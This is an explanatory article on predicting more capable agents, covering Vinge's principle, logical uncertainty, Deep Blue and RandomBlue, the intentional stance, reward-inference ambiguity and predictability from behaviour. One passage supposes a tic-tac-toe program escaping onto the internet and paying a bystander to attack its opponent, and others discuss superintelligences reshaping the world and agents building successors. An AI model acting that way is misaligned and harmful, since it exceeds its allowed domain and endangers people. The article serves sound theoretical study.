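# Predicting the Behaviour of a More Capable Agent, With and Without Access to Its Code

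## What does it mean to predict a more capable agent?

Predicting a more capable agent means forecasting the actions of an agent that makes better choices than the forecaster can, or the outcomes of those actions. A club chess player faces this problem when playing a master, as does a programmer whose own program outplays her, or any reasoner about to hand its work to a more capable agent. The subject belongs to agent foundations, a field on the border of logic, computer science and philosophy that studies idealised reasoners and what they would need to choose well.

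How well a forecaster can predict such an agent depends a good deal on what she can see. She may have only a record of its past behaviour, or she may have its complete source code, the instructions by which it decides. Even the complete code leaves something to predict, at least for a forecaster with limited time, and explaining why takes a few definitions.

### Agents, goals and policies

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, as a chess program takes in a position and outputs a move. In the standard model, the agent sends an action to its environment, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the exchange repeats. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this model mainly to criticise it for putting the agent outside the world it acts on. This causes few problems for a chess program, but more when the agent has to reason about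 itself.

A goal is an ordering of results that the agent's choices serve: for the chess program, a win before a draw and a draw before a loss. Because actions rarely have certain results, theorists attach a number to each result, its utility, and score an action by its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable the action makes each result:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over every possible result o of action a.

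If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then a move with a 60% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.75. The textbook agent calculates this score for every available action and chooses the action with the highest score.

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent would do given anything it might observe. "Play the legal move that comes first in alphabetical order" is a complete chess policy, though a very bad one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a policy maps each input to a probability distribution over decisions, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. A forecaster who knows an agent's goals exactly may therefore still predict its behaviour wrongly if the agent's model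 of the world differs from hers.

### Capability is relative

An agent is more capable than its predictor in a given domain if, with its own resources, it chooses actions that achieve its goals better than the predictor could. No single ranking covers all agents, because one agent can be more capable than another in one domain and less capable in a different one. If Anna beats Ben at chess but loses to him at Go, Ben is predicting a more capable agent when he predicts her chess moves, and Anna is when she predicts his Go moves. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, compares programs that can do little besides play chess or Go to bees and beavers, which build hives and dams but cannot study each other's work and come up with a honeycombed dam.

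Some domains leave no room for a more capable agent to do better. Players can explore tic-tac-toe completely, so a careful child can play it as well as any computer. Arbital calls a domain "rich" if extra computing power keeps yielding better solutions, as it does in chess.

The definition includes resources because the same program given a second per move and given an hour per move is, to a forecaster, two different agents. A predictor who has a day to study a move that the agent chose in a second may not be the weaker of the two. Memory matters in the same way. Knowledge works a little differently, since a predictor who lacks it may not recognise a solution even when someone shows it to her. Arbital's example is a person from the eleventh century who, however clever, could not tell from the blueprint of a modern air conditioner that it would work, because they don't know the physics.

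A commenter on the same entry objects that it switches between extremely powerful agents and agents that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. For prediction, it is safer to keep the second kind in mind, because a forecaster may be able to follow some of what such an agent does but not the rest.

### What to predict, and from how much

A forecaster can try to predict an agent's exact action, the outcome it will bring about, or a property that holds of everything it does. In chess, predicting an action means naming the move, such as knight to f3. Predicting an outcome means naming the result without specifying the moves that lead to it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would steer towards winning positions.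 Their inability to foresee its moves is an instance of Vinge's principle, which holds that in domains too rich for perfect play, a less capable agent cannot predict a more capable agent's exact moves. Predicting a property means showing that whatever the agent does will satisfy some condition, for example that every move it makes will be legal.

Predicting the outcome depends on knowing the agent's goal. If the program is secretly playing for a draw, the forecast that it will win fails. Proving that its moves are legal doesn't require knowing the goal. But because that proof holds equally for a brilliant program and for the alphabetical one, it gives an opponent almost no useful information, even though its conclusion is certain.

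The predictor's access to the agent varies separately from the target. With behavioural access, she sees only what the agent has done. Bellot and colleagues analyse this case, with an observer who sees the agent's decisions and their consequences but not the internal model behind them. With partial access, she learns something about the agent's code but not enough to identify it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, represent such knowledge as a probability distribution over the programs the other side might be running. One of their examples is knowing that two AI systems come from the same model family. They also count black-box queries, in which the predictor feeds inputs to a system and reads its answers, as partial access. Since queries reveal only more behaviour, it is cleaner to class them with behavioural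 access and keep "partial" for facts about the code itself.

Full access means having the complete source code or specification. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) draws on John von Neumann's point that a computer can both execute a program as a set of instructions and read it as a file. A forecaster with the code can therefore run the agent, provided she knows what it will observe and has the computing power, or she can read the code and reason about it without running it.

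| Access to a chess program | Action | Outcome | Property of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: a file of its past games | It gave the same reply to this opening in every recorded game, so it will give it again. | It beat every club player on record, so it will beat this one. | It never ran out of time in a recorded game, so it never will. |
| Partial: some of the code, or a fact about it | The list of prepared openings is readable and has one reply to this position, so that reply will come. | It shares its search routine with a program that beats masters, so it will probably beat a club player. | A readable final check throws out illegal moves, so it will play only legal ones. |
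| Full: all of the code | Running the code on this position, with the same settings, gives the move. | A proof from the code shows that it will force checkmate from this ending, whatever the defence. | A proof from the code shows that it never examines more than a million positions before moving. |

The forecasts in the top row are extrapolations, and one surprising game can overturn any of them. Those in the bottom row don't have this weakness, but they take work to produce. Running the code on a position takes as much computing as the program itself uses there. If the program is stronger because it searches for an hour on fast hardware, a predictor with a notebook and ten minutes won't know its move, even with the code.

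### Logical uncertainty

She faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, because working it out takes too much computation. For example, few readers know the trillionth digit of pi, even though the definition of pi fixes it and known formulas can produce it. They need only do the computation, without learning anything more about the world.

Other people have done that computation. Iwao (2022), in *A bigger piece of the pi*, reports that the 100-trillionth decimal is a 0, which she learned after running a program for 157 days. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports a newer record of 314 trillion digits. Anyone who looks up the trillionth digit relies on someone else's computation, but no one has computed the googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* discusses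 whether that digit is odd. The intuitive answer is a probability of one half, although logic already determines whether it is.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary, empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. To find out, she has to look at the coin. Or she may know the input but be unsure of the output because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she hasn't worked that out. She can then find the answer by reasoning alone.

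Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin, but not about the digit, which has a definite value that the reasoner hasn't worked out. One of the theory's laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In classical logic, any statement implies a true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit is a 7", and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should instead give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10%, as long as she knows no efficient way to do better.

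A predictor who has a stronger agent's code and input may still not know its next move, because they haven't worked out what the code does with that input. Demski and Garrabrant describe the extreme case of an agent who knows the exact mathematical description of her universe but is uncertain about most of what it implies. Real forecasters are usually unsure both what code the other agent runs and what that code would do.

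### Proofs about programs

A formal proof can reduce logical uncertainty about a program without running it. Such a proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (one of the system's starting assumptions) or follows from earlier statements by a rule explicit enough for a machine to check. The statements can be about programs as well as numbers. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), a paper on assigning probabilities to computations that take too many resources to run, gives as examples the statements that a certain computation will halt and produce a number above 7, and that an operating system's scheduler will not deadlock (get stuck with tasks waiting on one another).

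A proof can establish a property of a program's outputs without anyone working out the outputs themselves. Suppose a program takes a whole number n, doubles it, adds one and returns the result. Running it on a million inputs would show only that those inputs give odd outputs. A proof covers every input, because 2n is always even and an even number plus one is odd. Proofs about a chess program are far longer, but they can likewise establish that every move is legal without showing which moves the program will make.

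Such a guarantee depends on the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues assume that theirs is sound, meaning that every statement it proves is true. If so, finding a proof guarantees that the program behaves as the statement describes. Failing to find one does not show that the statement is false, because the programs they study search only for proofs up to a set length, and a true statement may have only longer proofs, or none.

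### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the theory of agents that predict each other uses one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a gentler version in which Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must choose whether to keep the cap or give it away without knowing what the other will do.

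Each player values their own cap at 1 and the other player's cap at 3. If they swap, each has 3. If both keep their caps, each has 1. If Bill keeps his and Rose gives hers away, he has two caps, together worth 4 to him, and she has nothing. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting". Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
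| Bill defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better for him whatever she does, which means it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same is true for Rose. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing alone. However, both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1.

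The argument for defecting uses no forecast because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only their own payoffs. Prediction matters once one player's move can depend on it. Suppose Rose can foresee what Bill will do, and her rule is to give her cap exactly when he will give his. Bill then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he cooperates. But once Rose foresees his gift, she would get 4 by keeping her cap, so Bill is safe only if he can foresee that she will stick to her rule. Program games, in which players submit programs that read each other's source code and then choose the moves, model this mutual foresight mathematically. An outcome forecast is little help here without an action forecast, because the game ends after one move each and each player needs to know the other's move.

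### Strangers and successors

Neither Bill nor Rose chose the other's goals or way of deciding. An agent that is thinking of changing its own system, by contrast, has to judge a successor, the agent that results when an agent builds another or rewrites itself. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the initial agent gets to decide exactly what that successor looks like. It can choose the successor's goals and code, but if the change is worth making, it can't foresee every action the successor will take, because the change is meant to produce an agent that chooses better than the initial agent can.

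Theorists use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about an agent, especially one's own later self, without knowing its exact future actions. A driver does this when she plans a route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to her later self. According to Arbital, an agent also does this when it considers whether another minute of thought would help, since it cannot know in advance what it will think of. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time.

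Self-prediction is still not easy, because an agent may be unable to write out its own goals in full, and then it cannot check whether a successor serves them. But the two tasks call for different forecasts. A chess player who must respond to the next move needs to know what it will be, while a programmer deciding whether to let her chess program search deeper needs to know only whether it will win more games.

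## Why can a stronger agent's success be easier to predict than its moves?

The idea goes back to a story that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge could not sell. *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966, according to Author Wars. He never wrote the sequel he had in mind, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, but he once tried something similar. In Vinge's account, quoted by Arbital, the rejection letter from *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

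An author can easily write that a genius wins a war. Writing how she wins it is harder, because the author has to devise her plan and can't devise one beyond his own ability. He can partly compensate by spending a month on a decision that she makes in a second. Vinge concluded from this that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass beyond human understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, drew a narrower conclusion in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), arguing that someone who can't foresee what a stronger mind will do may still be able to foresee what it will achieve.

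### The argument for Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues from Deep Blue. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Suppose a chess player can work out, in any position and with her own time and equipment, exactly which move Deep Blue would choose.
2. She can make any move that she can name.
3. She could therefore make Deep Blue's move every time, and would play as well as Deep Blue.
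4. But Deep Blue plays better than she can with her own time and equipment.
5. So she cannot work out Deep Blue's move in every position.

Step 2 holds in chess, where anyone can move a piece, but not in athletics, where a spectator can predict that a sprinter will finish in under ten seconds without being able to do it herself. The argument therefore covers agents who are better at choosing what to do, but not those who are better only at carrying it out.

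Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a more general version of the argument. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The argument skips a step, since someone who foresees every chess move of such a system has only matched it at chess. It also shows only that she will mispredict some decisions, and Yampolskiy accepts that she may still do better than chance.

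The argument therefore rules out reliably predicting Deep Blue's move in every position in the time the predictor takes to choose her own. She could get its moves by working through its program by hand, but that would take far longer. The argument is also consistent with her guessing right most of the time. If she predicts 95% of the moves correctly, with independent errors, she gets every move right in a 40-move game with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of games she would depart from Deep Blue's play at least once, and one bad departure can lose a game.

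Simple domains such as tic-tac-toe are another exception, because step 4 fails when the predictor already plays perfectly. Her opponent's exact move may still surprise her, since every opening move leads to a draw with best play and a perfect player has no reason to prefer one, but the surprise does not worsen her result. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that the domain has to stay closed. A tic-tac-toe program that found a way onto the internet could pay a bystander to attack its opponent, and it would then be acting in a far richer domain than the game itself.

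### How often do weaker players find the stronger player's move?

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) is mainly about predicting human moves, but it also measures how often different chess programs chose the same move. The test used about 4.5 million positions from human games on the website Lichess, leaving out the first few moves of each game.

Stockfish is a conventional chess engine, weakened here by limiting how deep it could search. Leela is a neural network that learns by playing against itself. The versions used came from different stages of its training and had internal ratings from 1000 to 3200. Maia uses a similar network but was trained on human games to predict what a human would play. Maia 1100 imitates players rated around 1100, well below the Lichess average of 1525.

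| Player | Same move as Stockfish at depth 15 | Same move as Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish at depth 1 | 45% | 47% |
| Stockfish at depth 11 | 69% | 47% |
| Stockfish at depth 15 | – | 47% |
| Leela 1000 | 23% | 28% |
| Leela 2700 | 40% | 62% |
| Maia 1100 | 42% | 57% |
| Maia 1900 | 46% | 63% |

These are the success rates of the crude forecast "it will play what I would play". A middlegame position typically has about thirty legal moves, so picking one at random would succeed about 3% of the time. Even a weak player does much better, partly because some positions have a single, obvious good move, such as retaking a piece. A predictor trained on the stronger engine's own games might do better than these figures, so although they fit Vinge's principle, they don't show how well the best possible predictor would do.

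They also count against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The rule looks roughly right within one family of programs, where versions closer in strength agree more often, but it fails across families. Maia 1100 matched Leela 3200's move 57% of the time, while Stockfish at depth 15, the strongest engine in the test, matched it only 47% of the time. This is probably because Maia and Leela have similar networks. Predictability seems to depend on how similarly two players choose moves as well as on the gap in their strength.

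### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecaster who can't name Deep Blue's next move can still give each legal move a well-calibrated probability, meaning that Deep Blue plays the moves she gives 5% about 5% of the time. If there are twenty legal moves and she has no idea which is best, she can give 5% to each.

Arbital uses such a forecast to build an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks its move in every position at random, using the probabilities that the forecaster gave for Deep Blue. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

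For example, a player may have to choose between two moves, A and B, one of which wins and the other loses. The forecaster thinks each is equally likely to be the winning move. A strong player sees which move wins and plays it, while RandomBlue picks either move with equal probability. The table gives the forecaster's probability for each combination.

| | A is the winning move | B is the winning move |
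|---|---|---|
| Strong player plays A | 50% | 0% |
| Strong player plays B | 0% | 50% |
| RandomBlue plays A | 25% | 25% |
| RandomBlue plays B | 25% | 25% |

Adding across the rows gives each player a 50% chance of playing A. But the strong player wins in both cases that can occur, while RandomBlue wins only when its coin matches the winning move, which is half the time. The strong player's choice depends on which move wins and RandomBlue's doesn't, but a list of probabilities for the next move doesn't show this difference.

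The same holds for players in between. If a player finds the winning move with probability q, the forecaster's probability that it plays A is

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. The player's chance of winning, however, is q. A perfect player has q = 1 and RandomBlue has q = ½. A player who sees the winning move and deliberately avoids it has q = 0, and its next move is just as hard to predict.

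This depends on the forecaster's logical uncertainty about which move wins. If she worked out that A wins, she would give the strong player a 100% chance of playing A. RandomBlue, which copies her probabilities, would then also play A, so the two players would no longer differ.

The gap grows over a whole game. Suppose the game consists of ten such choices in a row, and one mistake loses. The forecaster has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten of the strong player's moves, yet she is certain that it will win. RandomBlue has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning. Arbital calls the forecaster's state of mind about the strong player Vingean uncertainty. As she comes to think an agent more capable, she becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final result.

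### What a surprising move means

The two players' unexpected moves also give her different reasons to worry. Suppose her opponent can either retake a knight or give up its queen. She thinks it has a 60% chance of winning if it retakes the knight. She thinks the queen sacrifice is 95% likely to be a blunder, which would leave it a 10% chance of winning, and 5% likely to be brilliant, which would leave it a 95% chance. To isolate this choice, suppose also that Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in either case.

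If Deep Blue can tell whether the queen sacrifice works, it will make the sacrifice only when it is brilliant. She therefore gives the sacrifice a 5% probability, and RandomBlue makes it at random with that same probability. Before the move, she gives Deep Blue a 62% chance of winning and RandomBlue a 58% chance. If Deep Blue then sacrifices the queen, she raises its chance to 95%. If RandomBlue does, she lowers its chance to 14%, because a random choice is no evidence that the sacrifice works.

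A surprising move from a strong player can be good news for its opponent. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* points out that the unexpected move may be better than it looked, or the expected move may be worse. If Deep Blue retreats instead of retaking the knight, perhaps retaking it would have led into a trap that the forecaster had set without noticing, in which case Deep Blue is doing less well than she thought.

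She also has to be right about how her opponent chose the move. According to a disputed story about the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, a bug made the machine pick a move essentially at random. Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist, doubted this in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* because he would have expected Hsu, one of the machine's builders, to mention it in his book. If the story is true, Kasparov faced something like RandomBlue for one move, and an observer who thought the move was deep would have been wrong.

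### Instrumental efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes a case in which a forecaster shouldn't trust her impression that an opponent has made a mistake at all. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to her, within a domain, if its strategy always serves the agent's goals at least as well as the best strategy she can think of. The agent may still make errors, but she can't identify them in advance.

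The stock market is a familiar comparison. Share prices are often wrong, as later crashes show, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which large companies' shares will rise by 10% in the next month. A person who thinks she can predict such a rise should doubt her own reasoning before the price. The comparison applies only to estimates, because a market sets prices but doesn't choose strategies.

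A forecaster can sometimes predict what an efficient agent won't do. If she can think of a plan Y that serves the agent's goals better than X, she can predict that it won't do X. She can't conclude that it will do Y, because it may have found a plan better than Y. If it does X after all, she missed a flaw in Y or a merit in X.

Efficiency is a stricter condition than greater capability, which requires only that the agent choose better than the predictor on the whole. According to Arbital, the best chess programs of the time were efficient relative to an ordinary person but not relative to every human, since a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. Large companies aren't efficient either. They can do many things that no individual could, but outsiders often recognise a company's bad decision years before the company corrects it, and its share price may jump on the day it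 dismisses its chief executive.

A commenter on the entry objects that very little depends on efficiency. Most systems that people discuss are smarter than humans in some ways and not in others, and the commenter sees nothing special about the point where they become smarter in every way. This seems right for predicting success. In the two-move example, a player that finds the winning move 90% of the time is a strong favourite, although it isn't efficient relative to someone who can spot some of its errors. Efficiency matters more when a forecast depends on the agent overlooking something the forecaster has noticed.

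### When does outcome prediction fail?

Yudkowsky describes a weak chess player who believes that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster. To guess either man's next move, she can only look for the best move she can find, so she makes the same guess for both. Her belief affects only how likely she thinks Kasparov is to win.

His other example is a passenger whose friend drives her to the airport in a city she doesn't know. She can't predict any of the turns, but she can predict that they will arrive, even if she doesn't know where the journey began. Most forecasts that skip the intermediate steps could also be used to predict them, but hers can't. For example, if a coin starts on heads and someone turns it over every minute, a simple rule gives the face it will show after 100 minutes, and the same rule works for minute 37.

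It does require her to know what her friend wants, just as anyone predicting that a chess program will win has to assume it is trying to win. But people don't always need to know the exact goal. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. Someone who found it could recognise the cables as an efficient way to move electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

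The passenger also needs some evidence that her friend is a competent driver and knows the city. If she has heard on the radio that the bridge is closed and he hasn't, she can predict a wrong turn, even though he knows the roads far better than she does. *Vingean Agency* describes the opposite extreme, in which Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. He doesn't need to track her beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything.

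Even a skilled agent with a known goal can succeed only if its situation allows it. Kasparov, for example, can't win a chess game against anyone once he has only a king left.

Another strong agent on the other side causes a similar problem. A club player in 1997 could be sure that either Kasparov or Deep Blue would beat her, but this told her very little about which of them would beat the other. Kasparov had won their match the year before. This time he lost, and Boyd, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, asks whether he was outmatched or the machine was lucky. The Elo system for rating chess players expresses the same point with a formula. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

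1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91, and equal ratings give 0.5. The formula doesn't include the forecaster's own rating, so someone who plays chess badly can still predict the result confidently when the players' ratings are far apart. Even an excellent player can't do this when the two are evenly matched.

The same conditions apply to Vinge's claim that the world after superhuman intelligence will be beyond understanding. Yampolskiy quotes a reply by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that people could predict the broad shape of such a world from the values of whoever creates the superintelligence, because the superintelligence would have the power to reshape the world to fit those values. Like the airport forecast, this prediction needs a known goal and no equally strong opponent. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist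 Michael Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. That requires no knowledge of anyone's goals, but it rules out much less.

### Unpredictable agents that are no stronger

RandomBlue shows that an agent can be hard to predict without being any good, and weak human players are another example. Stockfish at depth 15 plays far better chess than the amateurs McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg studied, but it chose the same move as players rated around 1900 only 41% of the time, and as players rated around 1100 about 36% of the time. Maia, which the researchers trained to predict human moves, reached 53% at best. Vinge's principle doesn't explain these failures, because the predictor is the stronger player.

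Part of the reason is that mistakes are harder to foresee than good moves. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version of the model, found that predictions generally became less accurate as the human's moves got worse. People try to avoid mistakes, so the ones they make tend to be more random. Failing to predict an opponent's moves therefore doesn't by itself show that the opponent is better.

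Arbital uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for the wider problem of an agent whose possible strategies a person can't survey in advance. Superior ability is the classic cause, but a less competent agent can also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. In strong uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that the predictor doesn't, so the predictor is like the eleventh-century reader of the air conditioner's blueprint.

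A predictor may also fail to foresee an agent's actions because she hasn't tried. *Vingean Agency* gives the example of ants looking for food in a house. Even for someone who understands how ants find food, it usually takes less effort to assume that they will find it than to work out their route.

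## What can be predicted from behaviour alone?

Someone who assumes that ants will find the food, without asking how, is using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. She treats the ants as if they wanted food and had some idea of where to look, and expects them to act sensibly given those wants and beliefs. The method suits a predictor with only behavioural access because it requires no knowledge of how an ant works.

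### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced the intentional stance with the example of a chess computer. An opponent taking this stance works out the most rational move, given the rules, the goals of chess and the information the machine has, and predicts that the machine will play it. An opponent who knows the program could instead follow its instructions to find its reply to any move (the design stance), and one who knows the circuits could in principle trace the electricity through them to find the move (the physical stance). Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complicated for either of these two methods, even for their own designers, but that an opponent could still use the intentional stance.

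Dennett called such predictions precarious. The opponent may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or several moves may be equally good. She may also be worse than the machine at finding the best move, which is the same problem that Vinge's principle describes.

The intentional stance can still narrow down what an agent will do, though it is better for ruling out actions than for predicting the exact one. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that a typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, and sometimes a single forced one. Similarly, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but someone who knows him may be very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

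Prediction from behaviour can also work with very little evidence. Dennett imagines a Martian physicist who predicts human movements particle by particle, competing against an ordinary person. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who will pick up some wine and bring the boss home to dinner within the hour. Both predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The person can predict this from the phone call and some idea of what people want, without calculating every near-collision on the way as the Martian must.

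She gets that idea from Dennett's rule of thumb, which is to assume an agent has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position. For example, she assumes that a person believes the relevant facts their experience has made available, and wants things such as food, comfort and survival. Unusual beliefs and desires need a special explanation.

The intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, is worth using only where it gives predictions that the predictor didn't already have. A predictor who can adjust the beliefs and desires freely can explain anything. Suppose a lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This explains why it stays put, but Dennett argues that everyone already knew it would and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

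### The same behaviour can serve different goals

To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an observer has to decide which actions serve those goals and which are mistakes. Suppose a chess player keeps offering draws when she is ahead. She may want to win but misjudge the positions, or she may judge them correctly and prefer a safe draw. Both explanations fit all her games. But if she starts using a computer that evaluates positions reliably, she will stop offering these draws if she had been misjudging the positions, and continue if she prefers the safe draw.

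*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this ambiguity is general. The paper models an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

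An observer who knows an agent's whole policy π in an environment can already predict its every action there, so further black-box testing in that environment would add nothing. But what she knows is compatible with any reward function R, because for every R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway.

When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd explanations are very short. In one, the agent has no goals and just follows π, and in another, its only goal is to do whatever π prescribes. Each needs little more than a description of π, and no explanation that generates π can be much shorter than that.

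Simplicity also fails to separate a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Reversing both the planner and the reward therefore leaves the policy unchanged:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

A player who wants to win and chooses good moves behaves exactly like one who wants to lose and consistently chooses bad moves for that goal. Describing the second player takes only a few more symbols than describing the first.

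They also argue, without proving it, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for instance, exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she will pay for wine by less. This is good evidence that a reasonable explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the reasonable explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. The problem of opposite goals remains whether or not it is the shortest.

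People still judge each other's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Dennett's rule of thumb supplies such assumptions, since an observer who expects people to want food and act fairly sensibly never considers the reversed person. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of someone may predict about equally well, but thinks it is negligibly rare in practice for two such interpretations of a human to differ radically. This is plausible because humans know each other well. An observer has less reason to trust her starting assumptions about an agent with an unfamiliar design.

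Someone who only wants to predict π in the same environment doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because every compatible explanation gives the same actions. The choice between them matters when the agent becomes more capable, as when the chess player gets her computer, or when it faces a situation that the known policy doesn't cover.

### Known goals, unknown beliefs

Bellot and colleagues study new situations but remove the ambiguity about goals. They assume the observer can see the utility the agent is trying to maximise, but not the model of the world it uses to do so.

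Bellot and colleagues represent that model as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others and on hidden factors. We can use such a model to predict what usually happens and what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value, as when a drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. They don't claim that the agent contains a diagram of causes, only that such a model can represent its behaviour.

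An agent is called grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision there. This is a reasonable assumption about an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. The observer knows the same probabilities, because she has seen what happened after each decision.

An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better in every model that fits what she has seen. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision she rules out is the dangerous one.

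### Two models that fit the same data

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, d0 and d1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which naturally have a certain blood pressure, z. The observer knows only how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment, not which type any patient is.

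A second drug now sets everyone's blood pressure to z. The table gives two models of what will happen to each type, and both fit all the original data.

| Patient type | Naturally has z? | d0 before | d1 before | d0 with drug, model 1 | d1 with drug, model 1 | d0 with drug, model 2 | d1 with drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Fails | Works | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
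| 2 | No | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 3 | No | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Yes | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 5 | No | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| Success rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Once the second drug is introduced, an agent with model 1 will keep choosing d1, as an observer might expect because d1 was the better treatment before. An agent with model 2 will switch to d0, even though both agents had the same beliefs about every treatment in the original environment.

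The models match for types 1 and 4 because the drug changes nothing for patients who already had blood pressure z. They can differ for everyone else, since nobody has seen those patients with that blood pressure. The observer can use this to calculate how much the agent could prefer one treatment to the other.

She starts with the model that is worst for d1. In it, d1 works only for the patients who naturally have z and recover on d1, and fails for everyone the data don't cover. The same model is as kind as possible to d0, which fails only for the patients who naturally have z and don't recover on d0. If d1 still comes out ahead, it is better in every model that fits the data, and the agent won't choose d0. With Y = 1 for recovery and Y = 0 for failure, the condition is

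P(z, Y=1 under d1) + P(z, Y=0 under d0) − 1 > 0.

The left side is the smallest possible advantage of d1 over d0 in the agent's model. Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the general version, which also covers graded utilities and agents that see some facts about the patient before deciding. An observer can rule out a decision exactly when the worst case for some other decision, among all models that fit the data, is better than the best case for this one. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, the data fit models in which different decisions are best.

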